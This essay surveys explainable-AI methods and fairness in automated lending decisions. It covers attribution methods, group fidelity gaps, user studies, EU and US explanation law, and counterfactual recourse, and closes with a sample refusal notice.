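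These measures conflict even for better models. Suppose a new model approved 90% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, whatever their sex. Its error rates would be equal, but it would approve 78.6% of women and 82.2% of men, because a larger share of men would repay. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, cites proofs that equal selection rates, equal error rates and equally reliable risk estimates can't all hold when the groups' true outcome rates differ. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure before they test whether explanations make decisions fairer.

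Selection rates are easier to measure than error rates, since they don't depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Both are unreliable for small groups. In a group of five, one decision changes the approval rate by 20 percentage points. For this reason, Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* for statistical tests instead of a fixed threshold such as 0.8.

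### What an attribution for sex shows

The variable p is 1 for an applicant who works part-time and 0 for one who works full-time. The model is F = p, where an output of 1 means refusal. It refuses 80 of the 200 applicants, so its average output is 0.4. The table gives explanations for the refusal of a woman who works part-time.

| | Sex | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 0.6 |
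| Observational SHAP | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Observational SHAP, which fills in missing features from people who share the known ones, gives sex some credit because sex helps predict working hours. Learning that the applicant is a woman raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.6, and learning that she works part-time then raises it to 1. If her working hours are learned first, they raise it from 0.4 to 1 and her sex adds nothing. Sex therefore gets the average of 0.2 and 0, which is 0.1.

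The gradient and interventional SHAP correctly give sex zero attribution, because the model doesn't use it as an input. But the model refuses three times as many women as men, so zero attribution doesn't show that outcomes are equal. Observational SHAP gives sex a nonzero attribution, which may alert the lender to the problem, but its value of 0.1 doesn't match the 0.4 gap between the groups. This attribution could also mislead someone into thinking the lender used sex as an input. To find out how the groups fare, the lender has to count its decisions for each group.

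The refused woman can't do this, because she sees only her own explanation, "You work part-time", which is accurate and sounds neutral. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) notes that regulations justify credit-refusal notices as a way to prevent discrimination, although explanations are unreliable indicators of fairness. A provider can also make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

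### Auditing a model by comparing attributions

An auditor who has explanations for many applicants can learn more than any one applicant can. In the example, interventional SHAP attributes 0.6 to working hours for everyone who works part-time and −0.4 for everyone who works full-time. The average attribution is 0.2 for women and −0.2 for men. The difference of 0.4 equals the gap in refusal rates, so working hours account for the entire gap. Attributions can therefore help locate the source of a gap that the auditor has already measured.

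Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, compare whole distributions of Shapley values instead of averages. They train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from the Shapley values alone. They define equal treatment as statistical independence between these values and the protected attribute. If that condition holds, the inspector can do no better than chance. In the part-time example, an inspector that predicted "woman" for a value of 0.6 and "man" for −0.4 would be correct for 70% of the applicants.

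*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that requiring groups to have the same attributions is stricter than requiring equal selection rates. Attributions add up to the output minus a constant, so groups with the same attributions must have the same outputs. Groups can still have the same outputs with different attributions because, as Ferrara explains, biases through different features can cancel out in the final decisions.

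For example, suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has recently changed jobs, which applies to 20 of the women and 60 of the men. If job changes are unrelated to working hours within each group, the model now approves women and men at the same rate, 32%. The attributions still differ, because part-time work accounts for most of the women's refusals and job changes for most of the men's. Exactly one of the two rules applies to 112 people, and an inspector could correctly guess the sex of 96 of them from the attributions.

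I think Ferrara goes too far in saying that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats groups differently. The lender's model treats a man and a woman identically if they have the same working hours and job history. Almost any model will fail the test if it uses a feature on which the groups differ, including missed payments if one group has more of them. A failed test is a good reason to ask whether the features are justified, but it doesn't show whether they are.

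Popoola and Sheppard propose comparing only people who have the same relevant features. If working hours count as relevant to repayment, the original part-time model passes, because a woman and a man who both work part-time get the same interventional attributions. If working hours don't count, the auditor compares all women with all men and the model fails. The result depends on a judgement about relevance that can't be derived from the attributions. Popoola and Sheppard also hold that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

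### Whether explanations are equally good for every group

Explanations can also be unfair if they are worse for some people than for others. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, imagine a model that wrongly diagnoses a man and a woman with identical symptoms. The explanation for the woman exposes the mistake, but the one for the man highlights plausible symptoms, so the doctor corrects only her diagnosis.

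Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They measured *fidelity*, here meaning how often the explanation's simple formula gives the same answer as the model. Overall fidelity was above 85%, but for the group where LIME did worst, its fidelity was 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points below the average, depending on the data and the model. The gap was largest for a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, with applicants grouped by race. It was at most 2 points for logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can imitate well.

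SHAP values always add up to the model's output, so SHAP had perfect fidelity, and no fidelity gap between groups, when it used every feature. That result doesn't show that SHAP serves all groups equally well. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to fewer features, as a short bar chart does, gaps appeared for SHAP too.

These gaps matter to an auditor who judges a model by its surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

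surrogate's gap in selection rates − model's gap = average error for one group − average error for the other.

For example, the part-time model approves 80% of men and 40% of women. If a surrogate understates the men's approval rate by 5 points and overstates the women's by 15, it shows rates of 75% and 55%. This halves the 40-point gap, although the surrogate's average error across all applicants is only 5 points.

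The differences in fidelity between groups seem to come partly from the data. In simulations, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found larger differences when the data omitted relevant features, when the groups' features had different distributions, and when the same features predicted different outcomes for different groups. Making the model fairer didn't remove the differences that Balagopalan and colleagues found. Refitting LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong didn't remove them either, but it reduced them on three of the four datasets.

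Dhaini and colleagues tested explanations of five language models on pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "she" and "he", and on defendants' records written as text. They used six explanation methods and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity. The scores for male and female texts differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but not negligible. This share ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a version of that method multiplied by the input, with SHAP at 59% and LIME at 57%.

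No method is clearly the fairest. Integrated gradients did best in Dhaini and colleagues' comparison, but *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), an earlier study of six methods on three datasets, found that integrated gradients and SHAP were more likely than the others to show differences between groups.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs of sentences and still found differences, so they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. But the models could still be responsible. A network can learn to output "male" unless the sentence contains a female word. Deleting "she" would then change the output and deleting "he" would not, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would score differently on the two sentences. An organisation that finds such a difference should check how the model handles each group before attributing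 the difference to the explanation method.

### Whether people recognise an unfair model

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the original COMPAS data, which gave weight to race, and half saw a model trained on data altered to reduce that bias. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

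- the weight of each feature in the model
- the percentage of past defendants in each category who had the predicted outcome
- the percentage of past defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this defendant's details that would have changed the prediction.

Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. Changing the defendant's race would have changed two of the predictions, and participants rated these two as less fair than the other four. They also rated the original model as less fair than the altered one.

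Explanations of the individual case exposed the unfair predictions better than descriptions of the whole model did. The difference was clearest between the list of changes and the list of weights. This makes sense because readers who are told that the prediction would have been different for a white defendant have little left to work out.

But whether people objected when an explanation showed that race had changed a prediction depended on their prior views. About a third of participants thought using race to predict crime was fair or were neutral about it, and they did not rate the original model as less fair. Participants who already trusted machine learning found predictions even fairer when they saw a description of the whole model.

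The experiment had no group without explanations. It also made unfair predictions unusually easy to find. Race changed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 test cases, but two of the six cases each participant saw were of this kind. The most effective explanation would also fail on the part-time model, because changing an applicant's sex never changes that model's decision.

Ratings of fairness are also hard to compare between experiments. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, at least 23 from the United States. Some studies defined fairness by how the results were distributed, and others by whether the process was consistent or whether people could have a decision reversed. A participant could reasonably call the part-time model fair because it applies one rule to everyone, and unfair because it approves half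 as many women.

### Whether the decisions become fairer

Goyal and colleagues tested all three claims in one experiment. Their 350 participants, recruited online, judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applications were real, but the researchers added a fictional sex and university to control the bias. One model used the applicant's sex, and another used the university, with the women's colleges on the list acting as a proxy for sex. For the ten applications in the first round, both models predicted repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women.

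Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution. The contributions were calculated from the model's own weights, so the explanations were exact, unlike those of a badly fitting surrogate. The table shows the chart's effect. "Approved" means that the participant expected the applicant to repay.

| Effect of adding the chart | Model uses sex | Model uses university |
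|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11, not significant |
| Women approved | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men approved | −4 points, not significant | No change |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

The chart helped people notice bias when it listed sex, but not when it listed a university. Their decisions became less fair in both cases. As with Jabbour and colleagues' biased medical models, people still followed the model when the explanation showed its fault.

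The participants' comments suggest that the chart gave them reasons to agree with the model. Without the chart, they relied on their own impressions of a university, but some who saw it followed the model and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

Accuracy rose because the researchers had assigned the fictional details so that women repaid less often. Participants who followed the biased model were therefore right more often. A bank that measured only accuracy would have judged these explanations a success.

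Before a second round of ten applications, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the 0.8 rule. They also told some of those using the university model which universities were women's colleges. Among participants who had the chart, this full warning raised the ratio of women's to men's approvals by 0.16. Without the chart, the warnings had no significant effect on the ratio. Participants who had both the chart and a warning made decisions no fairer than those of participants who had neither, so the warning mostly undid the harm the chart had done.

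The harm may also last. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations.

#### Explicit warnings about bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers asked 48 Americans, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole. They gave each criminal history to Black and white men and women alike, so the groups had the same records and reoffending rates. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and which features contributed to the bias.

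For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between groups, ignoring its direction. The table gives the averages in percentage points. I added the last row, which shows the accuracy gap that chance alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time about every group.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
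| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in parole denials by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in parole denials by sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Accuracy gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Participants had significantly smaller gaps with the warnings than when they decided alone. The researchers described the gain over AI advice without warnings as marginal. The AI recommended parole equally often for every group, so its advice may have narrowed the gaps without any explanation.

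The number of decisions is a more serious problem. Someone who makes only four decisions about people of each race can easily get three right for one race and one right for the other without any bias, and such chance gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. The measured accuracy gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the pattern in the table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

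The warnings were also simulated. A random number generator produced the charts, and the AI's advice was right only half the time, so the charts contained no information about a real model. If they made people fairer, they probably worked by reminding people to watch for bias, and a short written reminder might work just as well. The charts also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. A better test would give people the same number of decisions in each condition, include a group that sees only a written reminder, and use warnings that describe a bias the model really has.

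## Writing the explanation owed to the person affected

Loan officers can ask the developers or the supplier how a model works, but a refused applicant usually has only the lender's letter. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have therefore required lenders to explain refusals. These laws don't name a method such as SHAP or integrated gradients, so each lender has to decide which calculations to use and how to put the results into words.

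### What the law requires

#### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are made by a computer without human involvement. Article 22 gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets them demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

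Customers refused by a bank used to struggle to use these rights, because the bank referred them to the credit agency and the agency replied that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether the customer gets the contract. But as Hubrig (2026) points out in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, customers still had to prove that the score had largely determined the outcome, without access to the bank's internal procedures.

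A second ruling, in February 2025, addressed what the explanation must contain. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the company had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form.

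The Court of Justice of the European Union added that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. It suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to a court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

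Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that Germany's civil courts mostly carried on as before after these rulings. On 21 October 2026 the highest of them, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four cases brought against SCHUFA. It set aside the judgments that the claimants had won and sent the cases back to the appeal court in Dresden, so SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now.

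The court's reasoning favours applicants more than the outcome does. Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that applicants now have to show only that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at about the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that if the score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse by making a general claim of trade secrecy. SCHUFA's letters to the claimants in 2023 gave a separate risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The court considered these letters insufficient if the claimants do have a right to this explanation.

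Hubrig objects that people who want to know how their score works now have to wait until it harms them. The court also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for the consumer and which can differ from the scores lenders see. In a case described in OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), SCHUFA had given banks figures of 1.93% and 3.92% for the probability that the claimant would meet his obligations. His base score some months later was 9.91%. An explanation of the base score would not have told him how SCHUFA arrived at the figures it gave the banks.

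#### Newer European rules

Article 18 of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026, is more specific about loans. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a person to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the processing. The applicant can also give their view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Lenders must tell refused applicants about these rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18 also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision.

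Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises it as a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank therefore has to explain how its staff used the score, which no feature attribution shows.

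The start date of Article 86 is less certain. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so the delay may not cover it. This matters more to employers than to lenders, who already have similar duties under the Consumer Credit Directive.

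#### The United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, either automatically or on request. This duty is in the Act itself, so it does not depend on regulators' guidance about AI, which can change with each administration. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and these must be factors that it actually scored. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

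In other respects the American duty is narrow. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender could therefore comply without telling the applicant what would have changed the decision.

### Turning the attributions into a notice

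Suppose the bank has to write to the applicant with a debt of 2 and missed payments of 0.5. The score is min(1, a + b) = 1, and the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.7 or more. It could write the explanation as follows.

1. **Choose the comparison.** The commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose a typical applicant who only just qualified has a debt of 0.4, missed payments of 0.2 and a score of 0.6.

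2. **Calculate the attributions.** The refused applicant scores 0.4 more. If the debt changes first, it adds 0.4 and missed payments add nothing. If missed payments change first, they add 0.3 and the debt adds 0.1. The SHAP values are therefore 0.25 for debt and 0.15 for missed payments.

3. **Check whether the order depends on the method.** With a baseline of zero, SHAP gave 0.75 and 0.25, which also puts debt first. So does the uncapped sum a + b, in which the applicant's debt is 1.6 higher than the typical applicant's and missed payments are 0.3 higher. But debt's share of the total is 63% by the first calculation, 75% by the second and 84% by the third. The bank can defend the order, but it should not print a percentage as if it were a fact about the application.

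4. **Write the reasons in words.** "Your debt is higher than that of applicants who only just qualified. You also have more missed payments."

5. **Find out what would happen if the applicant acted on each reason.** The bank can do this by running the model again.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the missed payments | 1 | Refused |
| Halve the debt to 1 | 1 | Refused |
| Cut the debt to 0.3 | 0.8 | Refused |
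| Cut the debt to 0.19 | 0.69 | Approved |
| Clear the missed payments and cut the debt to 0.69 | 0.69 | Approved |

The first row shows the problem with a plain list of reasons. "Missed payments" is a true reason, because the model scored them and they counted against the applicant in the comparison. But an applicant who spent a year clearing them and reapplied would get the same score and be refused again.

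Leaving missed payments out of the notice would also be a mistake. The applicant needs a debt below 0.2 with their current missed payments, but a debt below 0.7 would be enough without them. Neither figure appears in the list of reasons or the attributions.

### Counterfactual explanations

The last two rows of the table are counterfactual explanations, because they describe applications that the bank would have approved. A program usually looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision:

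minimise d(x, x′) subject to F(x′) < 0.7.

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered one, and d measures the distance between them. The search needs only the model's outputs, so a lender can run it on a supplier's model. Huang and Grote (2026) add in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the results take few resources to produce and are easy for laypeople to understand.

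However, which change is smallest depends on how the program measures distance. The refused applicant's debt and missed payments add up to 2.5, so the total has to fall by a little more than 1.8.

- If distance is the sum of the two changes, every way of removing 1.8 points is equally small.
- If distance is a straight line on a graph of the two features, the best option is to clear the missed payments and cut the debt to just under 0.7. The distance is about 1.39, compared with 1.8 for cutting the debt alone.
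- If the program prefers to change as few features as possible, it will recommend cutting only the debt.

None of these measures reflects how hard the changes would be for the applicant. Repaying a large debt might take ten years, while the missed payments might disappear from the record in six months, or stay there for years whatever the applicant does. A lender that offers only one counterfactual therefore chooses for the applicant, and its choice may suit the lender better.

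A counterfactual also leaves out how to make the change. Huang and Grote cite earlier research on how features affect one another, as income affects savings. For example, an applicant who repays a debt from savings will have less of both. If the model counts both, the new application won't match the one the bank described.

An applicant who makes exactly the recommended change may still be refused, because the bank may have replaced the model or moved the threshold by then. Also, even if the application described in a counterfactual would be approved, similar ones might not be, so the bank should state a range if it can, such as "any debt below 0.2 with your present missed payments".

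### Changing one's situation or contesting the decision

All this advice assumes that the bank was right to refuse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish *recourse*, where people accept the decision and want to change their situation, from *contestability*, where they believe the decision was wrong and want the bank to correct it. If someone's file contains another person's debt, advice to repay it would be useless, because they need the bank to correct the file.

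Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which concerns a future decision, from contesting, which concerns a past one. The two also tend to involve different features, because useful advice for the future concerns things people can change, such as debt, whereas evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't, such as ethnicity. One counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve both purposes.

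Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant rejected by a company. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. Suppose the company would also have hired him if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on this second counterfactual, even though it involves a larger change by the program's measure. If the company told him only about the missing year, its explanation would be true, but it would conceal the one he needed, which is that he would have been hired if he were white.

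Making sure that people get the right counterfactual is hard. A model might reject a non-white woman who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own ethnicity, but would have been accepted as a white man. Checking one attribute at a time would miss this. Three suspect attributes give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023, even if each attribute has only one alternative value. The company also has little reason to look for the combinations that would embarrass it.

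### Why an explanation may prove only an error nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues make a more general objection to using explanations to contest decisions. They start by distinguishing two standards of correctness. A refusal is *normatively* correct if the applicant would have defaulted. It is *epistemically* correct if the applicant's true probability of default, given accurate values for the features the bank uses, is above the bank's threshold. A refusal can be epistemically correct without being normatively correct, because even a careful bank will refuse some people who would have repaid.

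Freiesleben and colleagues examine three versions of the usual hope that an explanation will expose a mistake by conflicting with common sense. They prove in each case that such a conflict means there is an error somewhere near the applicant, though the error may not be in the applicant's own decision.

**Counterfactuals and similar people.** Suppose two applicants each have missed payments of 0.5, but one has a debt of 0.19 and gets a loan, while the other has a debt of 0.21 and doesn't. If people this similar ought to get the same decision, the bank has made a mistake, though the mistake could be the approval. Different treatment is sometimes justified, for example when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18 and only the second can legally sign the contract.

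Suppose LIME shows that more debt slightly lowers an applicant's risk score. If more debt never lowers the actual risk, and LIME's surrogate fits the model closely enough, the model must have some probabilities wrong near this applicant. It may still make the right decisions. For example, if two similar applicants have true risks of 0.90 and 0.92 and the model swaps these values, both are still far above a threshold of 0.7.

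**Anchors and sufficient reasons.** An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for most cases near the applicant's, such as "if missed payments are above 0.4, the bank refuses 95% of the time". Suppose someone believes that high savings are enough to justify approving a loan. If more than 5% of the nearby cases have both high savings and missed payments above 0.4, the model must refuse some people who should have been approved on that view, but the anchor doesn't identify them. If the belief is true without exception, an applicant with high savings can use it to show that the refusal was wrong without an anchor.

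These results assume that the common-sense rule is correct. If it isn't, a conflict between it and the explanation proves nothing about the model. For instance, very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, so a model that treats them as slightly riskier may be right.

The argument about what such conflicts can prove is convincing. Nearly every model makes some errors, so a bank could admit that its model makes one on a similar case and still refuse to change its decision.

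### Evidence that bears on the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to overturn a decision by the bank's own standards.

#### Equally good models that disagree

The equally accurate models in a Rashomon set can disagree about an individual applicant. Suppose a bank trains 100 of them by varying the random seed and the settings, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If refusing is correct, 30 models are wrong. If approving is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. In general,

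P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

Disagreement is likely for applicants close to the threshold and for unusual applicants for whom the models' estimates differ widely. It is much less likely for someone whose debt and missed payments add up to 2.5 when the limit is 0.7.

This evidence seems better suited to getting a review than to overturning a decision. The 30% describes the bank's way of producing models, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If the applicant really is too risky, the bank's model is among the 70 that got it right. Agreement among the models doesn't prove much either, since 100 models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

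#### Wrong data

An applicant's file may contain errors, such as an old job, a duplicated loan or a court judgment against somebody with the same name. Suppose the refused applicant's debt is really 0.1, but the bank recorded 2 because it included a stranger's loan. With the correct figure, the score is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the bank should approve the loan. To justify still refusing it, the bank would have to argue that its own model is unreliable.

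Not every mistake has this effect. If the recorded debt is correct but the applicant has actually missed no payments, correcting the file leaves the score at 1. Applicants therefore need to see the data the bank used and find out what the model would have decided with the correct figures. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Huang and Grote independently propose something similar, which would also let Kenji test the counterfactual the company would prefer not to mention.

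A bank may worry that outsiders could use queries to copy its model or learn how to trick it. Limiting the number of queries reduces both risks. If the scoring list is published, people can work out the same results by hand.

#### Facts the model never considered

A model can use only the features it has, but people often know something relevant that isn't in the data. A student accused of cheating, for example, can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. The refused applicant might have a signed agreement that an employer will repay most of the debt next month.

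Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. The proof assumes ideal predictions with and without the extra evidence. In practice, nobody has a model that calculates the effect of an employer's letter, and applicants will send only documents that help them. Someone at the bank has to judge how much the letter changes the risk, so the right to a human review is worth little if that person can't consider evidence beyond the score.

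#### Whether people have a right to this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. This is plausible for the applicant's own data, and submitting new facts fits the right to express a view. The argument is weaker for models that reach different decisions. The 2025 ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a bank doesn't apply the 99 models it left unused. Training and checking those models would also cost the bank money.

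They conclude that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the right to contest. For the separate right to information, however, the Court of Justice suggested that describing how different data would have affected the decision might be appropriate. A counterfactual may therefore satisfy the duty to inform applicants without giving them grounds for a challenge.

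### How far explanations can still support a challenge

Freiesleben and colleagues credit Selbst and Barocas (2018) with the most detailed account of how explanations help people challenge decisions. In that account, an explanation lets people compare the model's behaviour with their own understanding of the world. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, something may well be wrong with the model.

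The disagreement is partly about how much a challenge has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse a decision. An error near the applicant can't meet the higher standard, but a surprising explanation may be a good reason to look at the file again. The bank then has to do what the applicant can't, such as checking the data or comparing other models.

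Some counterfactuals can do more. "We would have approved you if you were white" raises an ethical objection specific to the decision about that applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left such objections out of their analysis, so their theorems don't weaken this one. But a decision-maker is unlikely to volunteer such a sentence, and it would never be true of a model that discriminates only through a proxy.

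Explanations can also help people find errors in their data. An applicant who reads "your debt of 2" may realise that the figure is wrong. In that case the recorded value is useful, and an attribution of 0.75 printed next to it adds little.

#### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten widely used explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted each property by how strongly they thought the AI Act requires it. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 should be faithful, stable, short and somewhat resistant to manipulation. The scores in the table come from applying their ratings and formula to four of the methods, and the highest possible score is 1. DiCE is a program that generates counterfactuals.

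| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

LIME's low score fits the evidence that its explanations change from run to run. DiCE has a similar weakness, because it starts its search from a random point and can give the same applicant different advice each time it runs. A lender that uses such a program should save the results, or a second letter may contradict the first.

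The ranking is otherwise a matter of judgement. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised them by consulting the literature. They warn that the scores are not proof of compliance. SHAP gets full marks for crediting only features that matter and missing none, but its critics dispute that it does this. The formula also has no term for whether the person affected can act on the explanation. SHAP ranks first, yet the refused applicant could not learn from SHAP values alone that clearing the missed payments is pointless.

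### What a defensible notice contains

A lender can use an attribution to choose and order the reasons, but the rest of the notice has to come from elsewhere. It should contain:

- **The decision and how the lender made it**, including the threshold and the part played by staff.
- **The data**, with the recorded values and their sources, so that the applicant can spot mistakes.
- **The main reasons**, in order, with the comparison that produced them. If another reasonable baseline or method changes the order, the lender should present the reasons as equally important.
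- **What would and would not have changed the decision**, with at least two realistic options and a date until which the lender will honour them.
- **A way to contest it**, with the name of someone who can correct data, consider new facts and reverse the decision.

The lender should also record the model version, baseline and settings so that a reviewer can reproduce the explanation. To check whether the notices work, it should send volunteers notices about files with known errors and count how many volunteers find the errors. This is a better check than a fall in complaints, which the lender should not treat as proof that the notices work. In one experiment, explanations discouraged people from appealing against court rulings, but the experiment did not test whether the rulings were sound.

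For the refused applicant, the notice could read:

> We have refused your application because a computer model gave it a risk score of 1, and we refuse all applications that score 0.7 or more. No member of staff changed the result. The model used two figures, a debt of 2 from the credit agency and missed payments of 0.5 from our own records. Both are higher than for applicants who only just qualified, and your debt was the more important reason. Clearing your missed payments alone would not have changed our decision. We would have approved the loan if your debt had been below 0.2, or if you had had no missed payments and a debt below 0.7. We will apply these limits to any new application you make in the next six months. If either figure is wrong, or if we should know something else about your ability to repay, you can contact the reviewer named below, who can change the decision. You can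 also use our website to see what result the model would have given for different figures.
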